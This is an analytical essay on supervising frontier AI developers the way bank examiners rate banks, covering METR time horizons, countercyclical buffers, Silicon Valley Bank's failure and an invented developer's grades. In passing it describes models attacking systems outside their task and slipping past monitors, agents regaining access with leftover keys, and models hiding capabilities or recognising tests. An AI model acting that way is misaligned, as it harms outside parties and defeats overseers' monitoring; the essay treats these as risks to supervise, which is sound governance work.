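METR's time horizons give some idea of how large a jump to test. In its January table, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 121 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which came out about seven weeks later. That is one doubling, while the trend of one doubling every 88.6 days predicted about 0.6 of a doubling. The excess of 0.4 may be noise, because the two models' error ranges overlap and the next two leading models fell short of the trend. A jump of one full doubling above the trend would be more than twice the largest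 excess in the table for 2025, which is reasonable because a stress test should be worse than recent experience.

### A jump or a faster trend

A jump in capability uses up margin once, while a faster trend uses it up in every period. Anthropic's data could show either. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. The unreleased models don't fit that account, because progress after Mythos is also too fast.

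In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. If that increase applied to horizons that double every 88.6 days, they would double 3.35 times in 182 days instead of 2.05, and the extra 1.3 doublings would recur every half-year. The data include too few models to separate the jump from the steeper trend with much confidence, so an examiner should probably test the developer against both.

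Evidence from real work suggests all these rates could overstate the danger. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons than benchmarks do, because real tasks are messier than tasks a computer can mark. He adds that at an 80 percent success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

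OpenAI's figures support him on the level but less clearly on the growth. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of those lasting four to eight hours, up from 13 percent. The horizon at 50 percent is therefore only a few hours, compared with 16 hours or more for the best models on METR's tasks. But agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the horizon more than doubled in about seven months, provided the tasks were otherwise similar. Seven months is slow by the standards of the table above, but it is an upper limit on the doubling time.

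A low level leaves a developer's models further below any threshold that depends on research ability. It is less reassuring for cyber thresholds, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

### The countercyclical buffer

Banks tend to lend too freely in a boom and discover the bad loans in the slump that follows. Regulators use the countercyclical capital buffer to make banks hold extra capital during a boom, when risk is building up quickly across the industry. They release the buffer in the slump so that banks can absorb losses and go on lending.

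Under the Basel rules, national authorities set this buffer between 0 and 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. Their main guide is the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between a country's ratio of private credit to GDP and the long-run trend of that ratio. The suggested buffer is zero for gaps up to 2 percentage points, then rises linearly to 2.5 percent for gaps of 10 points or more. At a gap of 6 points, for example, it is 1.25 percent. Authorities don't have to follow the guide, but they must consider it and explain their decisions.

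The bank with one house loan and one company loan had capital of 16 against risk-weighted assets of 150, just above its requirement of 15.75. With the full countercyclical buffer, its requirement would rise to 13 percent, or 19.5, and it would be 3.5 short even though none of its loans had changed.

Mehta proposes a similar rule for AI in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. Controls on developers' internal models would tighten when capability surges across the industry and relax when growth slows. A Capability Surge Index would guide these changes by measuring how fast the leading developers' combined exposure has grown over a recent period. Two faster signals would supplement it: models reaching pre-announced dangerous-capability thresholds, and the slope of scores on standard tests of AI agents. The government body in charge would have to respond publicly to the index but would make the final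 decision.

Mehta doesn't give a formula for combining these signals, and the result could depend on which tests are chosen. In September 2026, an index based on ARC-AGI-3 would have shown an extraordinary surge, while one based on Epoch's index would have shown almost none. The credit-to-GDP gap has a similar weakness, because it can't distinguish a dangerous boom from the normal development of a country's banks. Mehta acknowledges that his index can't distinguish real acceleration from competitive racing or the spread of ideas. He argues that its purpose is to make officials justify their decisions against a common figure.

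The delay is a bigger problem. Regulators normally announce an increase in the countercyclical buffer up to a year ahead, and capability that doubles every 88.6 days would double 4.1 times in a year. Mehta would shorten the measuring period to between weeks and a few quarters, but even a six-month average could be too slow. If the rate of progress suddenly doubled, to one doubling every 44 days, a six-month average would show only half of the increase after 91 days, because half of its data would come from the slower period. By then capability would have doubled twice, using up the imaginary developer's whole margin. Mehta's proposal therefore needs the immediate controls that follow a dangerous test result, since the average alone could show the jump too late to prevent damage.

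A simpler rule, based on the formula for margin used, would tie the test interval to the doubling time. With a margin of two doublings and nothing set aside for a jump, a developer has at most 262 days in all when the doubling time is 131 days, but only 177 when it is 89. If it sets aside one doubling for a jump, those limits fall to 131 and 89 days. The rule would tighten automatically in a surge, and an examiner could check it from the dates of the developer's tests.

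After a surge, it makes sense to relax only some of the controls. A developer whose models have stopped improving can safely test less often, but the models keep the capability they gained, so they need the same protection against theft and misuse as before. Mehta's argument for relaxation is partly political, since he expects rules that loosen in calm periods to survive changes of government better than rules that only tighten. That may be true, but an examiner should loosen the test schedule, not the safeguards.

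### Racing and concealment

Rules that tighten when capabilities surge could encourage the behaviour they are meant to prevent. A developer that expects stricter controls in two months has a reason to finish its model in one, and a developer whose models have just improved sharply has a reason to keep quiet about it. Mehta lists this risk among the ways his system could fail.

He replies that the index looks back over a period, so a developer gains little by crossing a line the day before a deadline. He adds that controls would tighten gradually and predictably, developers would help set the thresholds, and auditors would have strong powers, with penalties for misreporting.

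Gradual steps should reduce racing. If a surge raised the minimum red-teaming for Model X from 1,000 weighted hours to 1,050, rushing to beat the change would save only 50 hours. If it raised the minimum to 2,000, rushing would save 1,000 hours and might be worthwhile. But gradual steps are poorly suited to the fast change that the rule exists to handle. The immediate controls after a dangerous test result are also the kind of sudden step that Mehta wants to avoid elsewhere.

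Applying each increase to models already in use would help. The countercyclical buffer covers all of a bank's relevant loans, not only new ones, so a bank that rushes out loans before an increase still has to hold the extra capital against them. Similarly, a developer that hurried a model into use before an increase would escape the stricter controls for only a few weeks.

Even with these measures, an industry-wide index gives each developer only a weak reason to slow down, much as one bank has little reason to lend less in a boom. Suppose five equally large developers each improve by two doublings in half a year, and then one of them speeds up to four. The average rises from 2 to 2.4. All five face tighter controls, including the four that did nothing new, and the one that sped up keeps its lead. The rule can still slow the industry as a whole, but discouraging the leader depends on the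 requirements based on each developer's own models.

The same arithmetic gives a developer less reason to hide its progress from the index, since doing so removes only a fifth of the total. It has much more to gain by hiding its own dangerous test results, because those would bring immediate controls on its models. Penalties matter most for hidden test results, and they work only if an auditor can find out what happened.

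Current arrangements are far from that, as Anthropic's treatment of METR's report shows. METR saw data on unreleased models, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that an explanation of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and show other developers how to go faster.

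That is a serious argument against publishing the details, but it doesn't apply to a confidential report to an examiner. An official body could collect each developer's figures privately and publish only the industry total, so rivals would learn that progress had accelerated but not how. Bank examiners similarly keep individual banks' grades secret.

However, METR had no legal right to the data and saw it at Anthropic's invitation. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that outside evaluators' access still depends on company policy and that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Mehta's system would also start as a voluntary pilot. Until auditors can demand the data, the developer with the most to hide can decline to take part, which would make the index least accurate during the surge it is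 supposed to detect.

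## How a weakness in one component spreads to the others

A developer's sensitivity grade depends partly on its capital, because a jump in capability does less damage when the safety margin is wide. The other components also affect one another. Examiners read the grades together because a bank can fail from a combination of two weaknesses that it could survive separately.

### From bad loans to capital

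*Composite Rating and Supervisory Actions*, a training text for bank directors, describes a "domino" effect that begins with problem loans. The bank loses interest income, spends more on collecting debts and has to set aside more money for losses, all of which reduce its earnings. It may also need more capital because it has become riskier.

Suppose the invented bank normally earns 1 a year and adds it to its capital of 8. Borrowers then stop paying on loans of 6. The bank loses 0.3 in interest, spends 0.1 on collection and sets aside 2 for losses, so a profit of 1 becomes a loss of 1.4. Capital falls to 6.6 in a year when it should have risen to 9. (These figures are illustrative.)

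Examiners give asset quality extra weight in the composite because of this effect. In the course's example, a bank has a 3 for capital, asset quality, management and earnings, and a 2 for liquidity and sensitivity. These ratings average 2.7, but the composite is 3, and the course notes that many directors would have chosen a 4.

### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

The trouble at Silicon Valley Bank started with interest rates. The bank served start-ups and their investors, and it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as they deposited the money they had raised. It put much of this money into long-term bonds backed by the US government or its agencies. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, the bonds it intended to hold to maturity had an average duration of 6.2 years, close to the 6-year duration of the invented bank's bonds. About 94 percent of deposits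 were uninsured and therefore at risk if the bank failed.

Interest rates then rose from 0.25 percent in March 2022 to 4.5 percent in December. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) puts the unrealized loss on the bonds held to maturity at $1.3 billion at the end of 2021 and $15.2 billion a year later. Recognizing the loss would have wiped out nearly all of the bank's $15.5 billion in equity, before any tax relief, but the bank carried these bonds at cost. Its main capital ratio was 12 percent, compared with an average of 10 percent at similar large banks.

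Meanwhile, start-ups were raising less money and drawing down their deposits. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of its other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. The sale was meant to strengthen the bank, but depositors took the announcement as a sign of distress.

Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew over $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day, for a total of about 85 percent of its deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review compares the withdrawals with those in two failures in 2008, when Wachovia lost about $10 billion over 8 days and Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16. Silicon Valley Bank lost more than 30 times as much on the first day as either bank lost on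 an average day.

### What the ratings missed

The inspector general's review lists the grades from the last two rounds before the failure.

| Component | May 2021 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 2 | 2 |
| Asset quality | 2 | 2 |
| Management | 2 | 3 |
| Earnings | 2 | 2 |
| Liquidity | 1 | 2 |
| Sensitivity to market risk | 2 | 2 |
| **Composite** | **2** | **3** |

Seven months before the run, the bank had satisfactory grades in all four components that might carry over to an AI developer. Its only grade below satisfactory was for management, which the comparison with developers leaves out.

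The 2 for asset quality was defensible because there was little doubt that the bond issuers would pay. The liquidity grade is harder to defend. Supervisors relied on the bank's large holdings of cash and bonds, but selling any of the bonds it was holding to maturity would generally have forced it to mark all of them down to market prices. Supervisors therefore gave the bank credit for the bonds under liquidity but took little off for them under sensitivity or capital. A common measure of stable funding also made the deposits look safe because it ignored how many were uninsured.

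Better evidence was available two weeks after the August ratings, when the bank's own stress test showed it was about $18 billion short of what it would need to survive 30 days. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* reports that supervisors accepted the bank's description of the gap as "operational". In October the bank changed its assumptions, which reduced the modelled need by about $13 billion without adding any cash. It had done something similar in April, when it responded to a breach of its interest rate limits by assuming that deposits would stay longer.

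The satisfactory grades also discouraged a closer look. Supervisors concentrate on areas with poor grades, so a 2 for sensitivity made a thorough review of interest rate risk less urgent, and they postponed it to the third quarter of 2023. In November 2022 they planned to lower sensitivity to a 3. But the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *2022 CAMELS Exam* (2022), a letter to the bank's chief executive, moved the formal ratings to early 2023 to "reduce redundancy" with another set of grades, and the bank failed before supervisors lowered the rating.

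The problem at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was long-standing, according to *Failure of SVB Oversight* (Rosengren and Comati, 2026). For a decade, the bank's share of uninsured deposits had been close to the 99th percentile for regional banks. Rosengren and Comati argue that US supervisors should act when a bank takes a risk, rather than when it has made losses, as they do now.

That seems right about this bank, though it is easier to say after a bank has failed. The same paper finds that many banks near the top of the rankings for uninsured deposits, or for bonds held to maturity, in 2022 were still near the top in 2025. They survived, so neither exposure alone necessarily makes a bank fail. Silicon Valley Bank had both, and the paper finds no bank with that combination in 2025. An examiner who graded the two exposures separately could reasonably have called each one tolerable.

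### An invented developer

The following developer and its figures are invented. The developer sells one model, Model A, and is training a successor, Model B. Capital here means the safety margin and excludes any money for compensation.

| Component | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 2 | Model A is two doublings below a cyber threshold after an allowance for error, and its safeguards suit a model at that level |
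| Asset quality | 3 | Model A attacks systems outside its task about once in 1,000 tasks, so safe use depends on a monitor |
| Liquidity | 3 | The developer needed 36 hours to stop every copy in a drill, and Model A would need about 40 to do serious harm |
| Sensitivity | 4 | The developer tests every six months and needs two more to strengthen its safeguards |

The grade for asset quality corresponds to "substandard" on the scale for individual models. Liquidity barely passes, with an operational ratio of 111 percent. Sensitivity gets the worst grade because capability that doubles every four months would use up the whole margin of two doublings in eight months, leaving no room for a jump.

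### A model far ahead of its forecast

Four months after the last test, the developer finishes Model B. It expected B to be one doubling above A, which would leave a margin of one doubling below the threshold. B is three doublings above A, which puts it one doubling past the threshold. This excess of two doublings over the forecast is a severe shock, since the largest excess over the trend in METR's data for 2025 was about 0.4 of a doubling.

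The true grade for capital is now 5, but nobody knows yet because the next test is two months away. The developer's records still show a margin of two doublings, just as Silicon Valley Bank's accounts still showed its bonds at cost. The staff start using B for programming immediately.

The safeguards were designed for a weaker model. Once the test reveals the problem, the developer will need another two months to build stronger ones. If it keeps using B throughout, B will run for four months with too little protection against theft and misuse.

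B also inherits A's defect. Say each model does 10,000 tasks a day and attacks an outside system in 10 of them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks attempted each day | 10 | 10 |
| Attacks the monitor blocks | 9 | 7 |
| Chance that an unblocked attack succeeds | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Average time between successful attacks | 1,000 days | 17 days |

B misbehaves no more often than A, but its attacks succeed 60 times as often. It gets past the monitor 3 times as often, and its greater skill accounts for the remaining factor of 20. The developer can expect three or four break-ins before the next test. The asset quality rating drops to 4 because the safeguards probably can't contain the defect.

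B also works faster. If it needs 12 hours to do serious harm, the operational ratio falls from 111 percent to 33 percent, even though the staff are no slower. The liquidity rating worsens to 4, and would be 5 if someone had stolen the weights. The break-ins may make the next recall slower still, since OpenAI's agents regained access in July 2026 with keys that earlier agents had left behind.

Sensitivity falls to 5 because no margin is left to absorb further growth. All four grades have fallen within a day of B's arrival, although the developer's procedures have not changed.

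Most single repairs would have helped only a little. Halving the recall time to 18 hours would raise the ratio to 67 percent, but the recall would still be too slow. A monitor that blocked nine of B's ten daily attacks would lengthen the time between successful attacks from 17 days to 50. Removing the defect would end the break-ins, but a thief could still misuse B. If the developer had tested B before anyone used it, the developer could have kept B isolated until the new safeguards were ready and avoided all the later steps.

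### Which links match the bank's

The hidden loss is the closest match between the two cases. In both, an outside change used up the protection while the official figure stayed the same, and the loss existed before anyone acted on it.

A shock affects asset quality more strongly at an AI developer than at a bank. A jump in capability directly increases the damage that an existing defect can do. Higher interest rates can push some of a bank's borrowers into default, but when rates rose, Silicon Valley Bank's bonds lost value without becoming more likely to default.

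The two cases differ most in the link from capital to liquidity. The bank ran out of cash because frightened depositors withdrew their money. Each had a reason to leave before the others, so their fear helped cause the failure. Harm at the developer doesn't require a panic, because B can break into a system while customers, investors and the public all believe that everything is fine. If customers learned that B was far more capable than expected, many would probably want to use it, which would increase the developer's exposure.

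The remedies differ for the same reason. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the US authorities protected all its depositors and, as Rosengren and Comati describe, let banks borrow against government bonds at face value. A promise of that kind can stop a run by removing depositors' reason to withdraw their money, but no promise to the developer's customers would slow Model B.

Keeping the rating secret is also harder to justify for an AI developer than for a bank. Bergin and Stiroh (2021), in *Why Do Supervisors Rate Banking Organizations?*, explain that bank ratings are confidential partly because disclosing a funding risk could make it worse. Publishing the developer's thin margin would not make B more capable, though it might attract thieves. Fear of a run is therefore not a good reason to hide the grade, although there is still a case for keeping security details private.

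Raising cash can use up a bank's capital. Silicon Valley Bank had to sell bonds at a loss to get cash, and the sale alarmed depositors. When the developer stops B, it loses some of B's usefulness and perhaps some revenue, but its safety margin doesn't shrink. Stopping a model early is therefore less likely than a bank's emergency sale to start the crisis it is meant to prevent.

Bad loans first reduce a bank's earnings, which gives its owners a reason to worry. That first step may be missing at an AI developer, because a dangerous model can sell very well. The developer's profits may then rise while its true margin of safety shrinks.

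### Where to count slow testing

Slow testing could lower the developer's capital grade, because it makes the margin less certain, and its sensitivity grade, because it gives growth more time to use up the margin. An examiner who lowered both grades for this reason would mistakenly count the same weakness twice.

Six months between tests and two months of building allow two doublings of growth, which reduces a margin of two doublings to zero. An examiner who counts the six months twice will get a lower figure. If the examiner first reduces capital because the test may be six months old, capital falls by 1.5 doublings, from 2 to 0.5. Subtracting the full two doublings for sensitivity then gives −1.5, although the six months were already deducted from capital.

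Slow testing should lower the sensitivity grade, because the danger of a long interval between tests depends on how fast capability is growing, which sensitivity measures. Grading this separately from capital also shows the developer what to fix. Capital would then use the margin measured at the last test, adjusted for weak elicitation and noise in that test but not for its age. This division is a proposal with no published source.

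An old test could then support a higher capital grade than the developer deserves, much as accounting at cost did at Silicon Valley Bank. To limit this, the examiner should date the grade and apply it only to the models tested. When staff begin using model B, the developer should get no credit for model A's margin until somebody has tested B. Some of the overlap then returns, but only because the developer is using a model whose margin nobody has measured.

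If the test then shows that B is past the threshold, the capital rating should fall as well. The margin has actually gone, so this isn't double counting.

Safeguards overlap in a similar way. They matter to capital once a model passes a threshold and to asset quality whenever a model has a defect. The examiner could sort them by purpose. Filters that stop customers from misusing a model would count under capital, and the monitor that stops a model from attacking outsiders would count under asset quality.

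The FFIEC saw little harm in letting one factor affect several components, and the case of Silicon Valley Bank suggests that leaving a weakness out of every grade is more dangerous than counting it in several. But it is better to give a weakness extra weight in the composite than in the component grades. The developer's original grades of 2, 3, 3 and 4 average 3, a level at which bank examiners consider failure unlikely. An examiner who had traced how slow testing affected the other components could have justified a composite of 4 before Model B existed.

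## Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Silicon Valley Bank earned satisfactory grades in an industry that supervisors have measured for decades. An AI developer would be harder to grade, for reasons that affect all four components at once. The argument for grading it anyway, as reconstructed here, has five premises:

1. A frontier developer, like a bank, takes risks whose costs fall partly on other people, and it knows more about those risks than outsiders do.
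2. Each of the four bank components does a job that somebody also has to do at a developer, such as absorbing errors or responding in time.
3. An outside examiner can measure how well the developer does each job.
4. Poor grades tend to come before disasters, and good grades don't.
5. Somebody can act on a poor grade in time.

If all five hold, a rating would help to prevent disasters. The case for the comparison is weakest on measurement and prediction.

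### Risks that do not add up

A bank can offset one risk against another because it counts everything in money. If the invented bank loses 2 on its loans and gains 2 on its bonds, its capital is still 8. A developer can't do the same with safety margins. Suppose its model is three doublings below a biological threshold and half a doubling above a cyber threshold. On average the model is 1.25 doublings below, but that average is useless because spare margin in biology doesn't stop anybody from using the model to attack a power company.

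Harm might serve as a common unit. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, relaying a report by Politico, describes a draft bill that would let the US government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. The same figures would apply to biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. If the two figures are equivalent, each death or serious injury counts as $20 million. An examiner could then add up a model's expected harm across all three categories, but would have to estimate how likely each kind of harm is, and nobody has the data to do that.

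A rating doesn't need the sum, however. The CAMELS composite is not an average either, so an examiner could grade each field separately and use the worst grade as the overall rating. This rule, which doesn't come from a published source, would catch the cyber problem in the example, but it would give a developer with one serious weakness the same grade as a developer with three.

### No accounts that have to balance

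A bank's accounts have to balance, so when an examiner marks down its loans, its capital falls by the same amount. A developer can report that its model has become safer without having to change any other figure.

But balanced accounts protect the public less than one might expect. Using confidential examination records, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) found in *Supervising Failing Banks* that banks correct their financial statements much more often just after an examination, especially if they are weak. In the quarter after an examination, a bank within a year of failure had a 30 percent chance of revising its equity downward and a 2 percent chance of revising it upward. Revisions that followed examinations can explain up to half of the fall in failing banks' capital over their last five years.

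Those banks' books had balanced all along while omitting the losses. Examiners found the losses by inspecting the banks, and they could inspect a developer too. The bigger difference is that an estimate of a model's safety margin may never be tested against an outcome, whereas a borrower eventually pays or defaults, which shows whether the examiner judged the loan correctly.

Computing power does have to balance. The hours that a developer's chips can run must equal the hours spent on training, testing and serving customers, plus idle time. An examiner who compared the developer's list of training runs with its electricity and cloud bills might find an undisclosed run. This would reveal a hidden model, but not how dangerous it was.

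### Harm that nobody can reverse

Most bank failures are orderly. Supervisors usually close the bank on a Friday and sell it to another bank, which takes over all the deposits. Correia and colleagues put the average cost to the deposit insurance fund at 23 cents per dollar of the failed bank's assets.

When banks get into trouble, people outside them lose too. In an OCC working paper, Gaul and Jones (2021) found that when the share of banks with high-risk ratings rises, lending shrinks and unemployment increases in the following quarters. Losses to outsiders therefore don't distinguish AI developers from banks, and they are a large part of the reason for supervising either.

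The comparison with banks breaks down because some of the harm an AI developer could cause can't be repaired. When a bank fails, another company can take over its deposits, but no one can take back a stolen model or revive the victims of an engineered disease. Supervisors can therefore tolerate much less failure among AI developers than among banks. The banking system survived even though about 550 of the roughly 10,000 banks in the study (5.5 percent) failed between 2000 and 2023. A rating system for developers that missed even one pandemic would have failed at its main task, even if its other grades were accurate.

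Central banks can also lend to a bank facing a run. Mehta acknowledges that no institution has comparable power to stop a misaligned system that is already spreading. More therefore depends on precautions taken beforehand.

His proposal includes a partial substitute. Developers and researchers would report dangerous findings to a government clearinghouse, which would alert standing groups of defenders. Separate groups would handle cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each would have agreed in advance how to isolate networks or revoke access. Developers would also write shutdown plans, modelled on the "living wills" in which large banks explain how they could be wound up. These measures could limit the damage from a model the developer still controls, but they would do little about stolen copies.

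Even banks face limits on the central bank's help. Bergin and Stiroh note that the law restricts how the Federal Reserve may lend to a bank with a composite rating of 5.

### Whether a stock market listing would help

Another difference, according to Mehta, is that no market continuously reprices a developer's risk. Investors price a private company only when it raises money or its shares change hands. Anthropic has filed for a stock market listing, which would let investors reprice it throughout each trading day.

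A share price can react to bad news about a company's management faster than any examiner can. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned on 12 November after reports that he had a close relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, and the company lost roughly $1 trillion in market value over the following days. The timing makes it hard to tell what investors feared. They may have worried less about a security lapse than about losing Huang, whom the board reinstated 11 days later.

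Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a company worth $1.25 trillion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm (the odds and the harm are invented). The expected harm is $100 billion a year, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $12.5 billion. Even with perfect information, the share price would reflect at most an eighth of the expected harm. A dangerous jump in capability might well raise the share price, because a more capable model can earn more.

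Deposit insurance dulls the market signal at banks too, which weakens the objection that AI developers lack one. Correia and colleagues found that sudden withdrawals very rarely came before a decision to close a bank, so the run on Silicon Valley Bank before it closed was unusual. Bergin and Stiroh quote a Federal Reserve vice chair who gave weak market discipline as a reason for supervising banks, and that reason applies at least as strongly to AI developers.

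### The pace of examination

The median gap between examinations in the study was 448 days. If capability doubles every four months, it would double about 3.7 times in that period. Even at banks, annual examinations can't always detect rapid changes, according to Cole and Gunther (1995).

Supervisors examine banks more often when they are worried about them. For banks within a year of failure, the median gap between examinations was 145 days, or 1.2 doublings at the same rate. The largest banks can be under continuous examination. A faster schedule would therefore need more examiners but no new method.

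Judgment is harder to speed up. The median examination lasted 24 days, and the median for banks within a year of failure was 43 days. Supervisors then have to agree on a grade and decide how to respond.

### How well ratings predict bank failures

A major advantage of bank ratings is that researchers can compare them with later outcomes. Correia and colleagues had data on more than 200,000 examinations, and the table shows the composite ratings they found.

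| Banks | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32% | 57% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| Within five years of failure | 6% | 46% | 12% | 13% | 24% |
| Within one year of failure | 1% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 70% |

In the final year, 87 percent of the ratings were 4 or 5. The chance of failing within three years was close to zero for banks rated 1 or 2, 6 percent for those rated 4 and 30 percent for those rated 5.

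For a randomly chosen pair of banks, one that fails within a year and one that doesn't, the ratings put the two in the right order about 96 percent of the time. A warning system based on the ratings could catch close to 90 percent of failures while wrongly flagging about 5 percent of the other banks.

Even so, most warnings would be false, because failures are rare. In an illustrative year with 10,000 banks and 23 failures, the system would flag about 21 of the banks that fail and about 500 that survive, so only 4 percent of its warnings would be correct. Supervisors can tolerate this because a false alarm may lead to little more than an extra examination of the bank, whereas a false alarm at an AI developer could delay its main product.

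The ratings are much less useful as an early warning. Of the ratings given within five years of failure, 52 percent were still a 1 or a 2. Over these longer periods, simple financial ratios predicted failure better than the ratings.

Some of the ratings' short-term accuracy is also circular, because supervisors both assign the ratings and help decide when a bank closes. If they rate a bank 5 and then close it, the rating partly predicted their own decision.

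Other studies suggest that the component grades are also informative. *The contribution of on-site examination ratings to an empirical model of bank failures* found that both the composite and specific components helped explain failures, and that a downgrade raised the risk more at banks that were already weak. Using data from 1984 to 2020, Gaul and Jones found that the composite and the management grade each predicted banks' later performance and risk.

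There is also evidence that acting on a bad grade works. Some banks alternate between federal and state examiners, and the federal ones tend to be stricter, so chance helped decide which banks faced strict examiners early in the 2008 crisis. Those banks admitted more losses and paid out less in dividends. They were also 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, compared with an overall failure rate of 3.4 percent. But supervisors closed the failing ones about a year sooner, and their failures cost the insurance fund less. The drawback was that lending fell. Correia and colleagues caution that their findings are preliminary and mostly concern small banks.

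### No such record for AI developers

Nobody can run these tests on AI developers. The FDIC has a dated list of bank failures going back to 1934, but people haven't agreed on what counts as failure for an AI developer, and no examiner has graded one on anything like these components.

There are also far too few AI developers for anyone to learn from experience whether a rating of 4 is really worse than a 2. Banks in the study failed at a rate of about 0.23 percent a year. At that rate, six developers would have one failure about every 73 years.

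A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. If six developers operated for two years without a catastrophe, each developer's annual risk could still be as high as 22 percent (the top of a 95 percent confidence interval, assuming their risks are equal and independent).

Smaller incidents are more common, and examiners could learn from them. An examiner who had graded developers' containment in early 2026 could have begun checking those grades against the break-ins that summer. Examiners could start recording dated grades now and compare them with later incidents. This approach assumes that minor and major accidents have similar causes, which is plausible for escapes from test environments but much less so for biological weapons.

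Mehta would also calibrate his measures through exercises. For example, one team would try to smuggle a model out of a developer or tamper with its training, while another tried to stop it. The organisers would measure how long the attackers went unnoticed and how quickly the defenders fixed the problems. Such exercises could test liquidity fairly well, because they measure response time directly. They are less likely to show whether a model with twice the Effective Compute-at-Risk is twice as dangerous. Another problem, for exercises that depend on a model's behaviour, is that the model may recognise the test.

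### False assurance

A rating with little evidence behind it could be worse than none if people trust it. Mehta raises this objection to his own proposal. His measures are "estimates layered on estimates", the industry may move too fast for supervisors to exercise judgment, and the US agency he would put in charge is currently disinclined to enforce anything. The ratios and tiers might therefore have "the appearance of rigour" without the conditions that make them work at banks.

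He replies that he is borrowing the function of the Basel rules, not their form. A capital buffer makes riskier banks hold more protection, and riskier models should also require more protection, even if the requirement looks nothing like a capital ratio. He treats his scores as a way to start collecting measurements, which the exercises may prove wrong.

This is a good defence of a trial, but it is weaker once other people start to use the scores, as the history of CAMELS suggests they will. Bergin and Stiroh write that regulators adopted the ratings in 1978 mainly to identify banks that needed more attention. Congress and the regulators later tied other decisions to them, such as limits on expansion and whether a bank may promise its executives large severance payments. People could start to use an experimental score in similar ways before anybody has tested it.

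As a precaution, a bad grade could bring a developer more scrutiny from the start, while a good one would earn no relief until examiners had enough evidence to trust it. Examiners could also decline to give a grade when the evidence is too thin. Neither rule comes from a published proposal. The drawback of the first is that developers would have less reason to cooperate, since a good grade would gain them nothing at first.

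### Judging the managers instead

The lack of good measures can also be an argument for the flexible supervision that Wills favours, because officials who can't write a sound rule about a model's safety margin can still investigate and demand changes.

An official who can't measure the danger directly has to rely more on how the company handles it, including whether its leaders listen to bad news and whether its safety team can stop a project. These questions belong to the management component, which this comparison leaves out. OpenAI's decision to let a suspicious test continue in June 2026 was a management failure, since its monitoring had already raised the alarm.

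In *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, Rossi argues that management is hard to quantify but critical to a bank's survival. He opposed this year's move to narrow the management component and would add a separate grade for risk management. He suggests basing that grade on the number and severity of supervisors' warnings, the qualifications of the board's risk committee, turnover among senior risk staff, and spending on risk management.

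Most of these would carry over to an AI developer quite easily. An examiner could count how many senior safety staff had left in the past year, or how often executives had overruled them, without needing a unit for measuring capability.

Even a conscientious, well-managed company can misjudge a model that hides what it can do. Management grades also depend on who gives them. Correia and colleagues cite research showing that CAMELS ratings depend partly on the discretion of individual lead examiners. Researchers can detect an unusually lenient examiner when there are thousands of banks, but they probably couldn't with half a dozen developers. A chief executive's charm might then affect the grade more than it should.

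Flexible supervision therefore puts more weight on management, and a full rating of a developer would need that component. The other four would still help, because examiners can more easily challenge reassuring answers in an interview when they have evidence such as a failed shutdown drill.

### Testing models like aircraft

Bank supervision is not the only model on offer. Its main rivals would examine different things.

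| Approach | What it examines | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Bank-style rating | The developer's condition and its ability to cope with trouble | Grades from 1 to 5 |
| Aviation-style testing | Each powerful model, in a few areas of risk | A decision on whether the developer may release it |
| FINRA-style body | The developer's compliance with industry rules, and its models | Rules, examinations and penalties |

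Amodei proposed the aviation approach in June 2026, with the Federal Aviation Administration as his example. Qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. Developers would also have to meet security standards and report serious incidents promptly.

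Testers who judge each risk separately avoid some of the problems with a bank-style rating, because they don't need a common unit or a composite score. The result also leads directly to a decision.

Customers can make an AI model more capable after its release, which passengers can't do to an aircraft. A test of the model also wouldn't show how quickly the developer could withdraw it. And an approach based on aviation would have the same calibration problem as a rating, because AI regulators don't have the long accident record that aviation regulators learn from.

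Who bears the burden of proof also matters. In his essay, Amodei wants the government to block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which suggests that a developer must show its model is safe. Under the draft bill that Truthout describes, the government would have to show an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and only federal judges in Washington could halt the model. Anthropic says the bill represents the framework it has advocated since June. But the bill seems much weaker than the rules for aircraft, and a court case could take longer than an attack.

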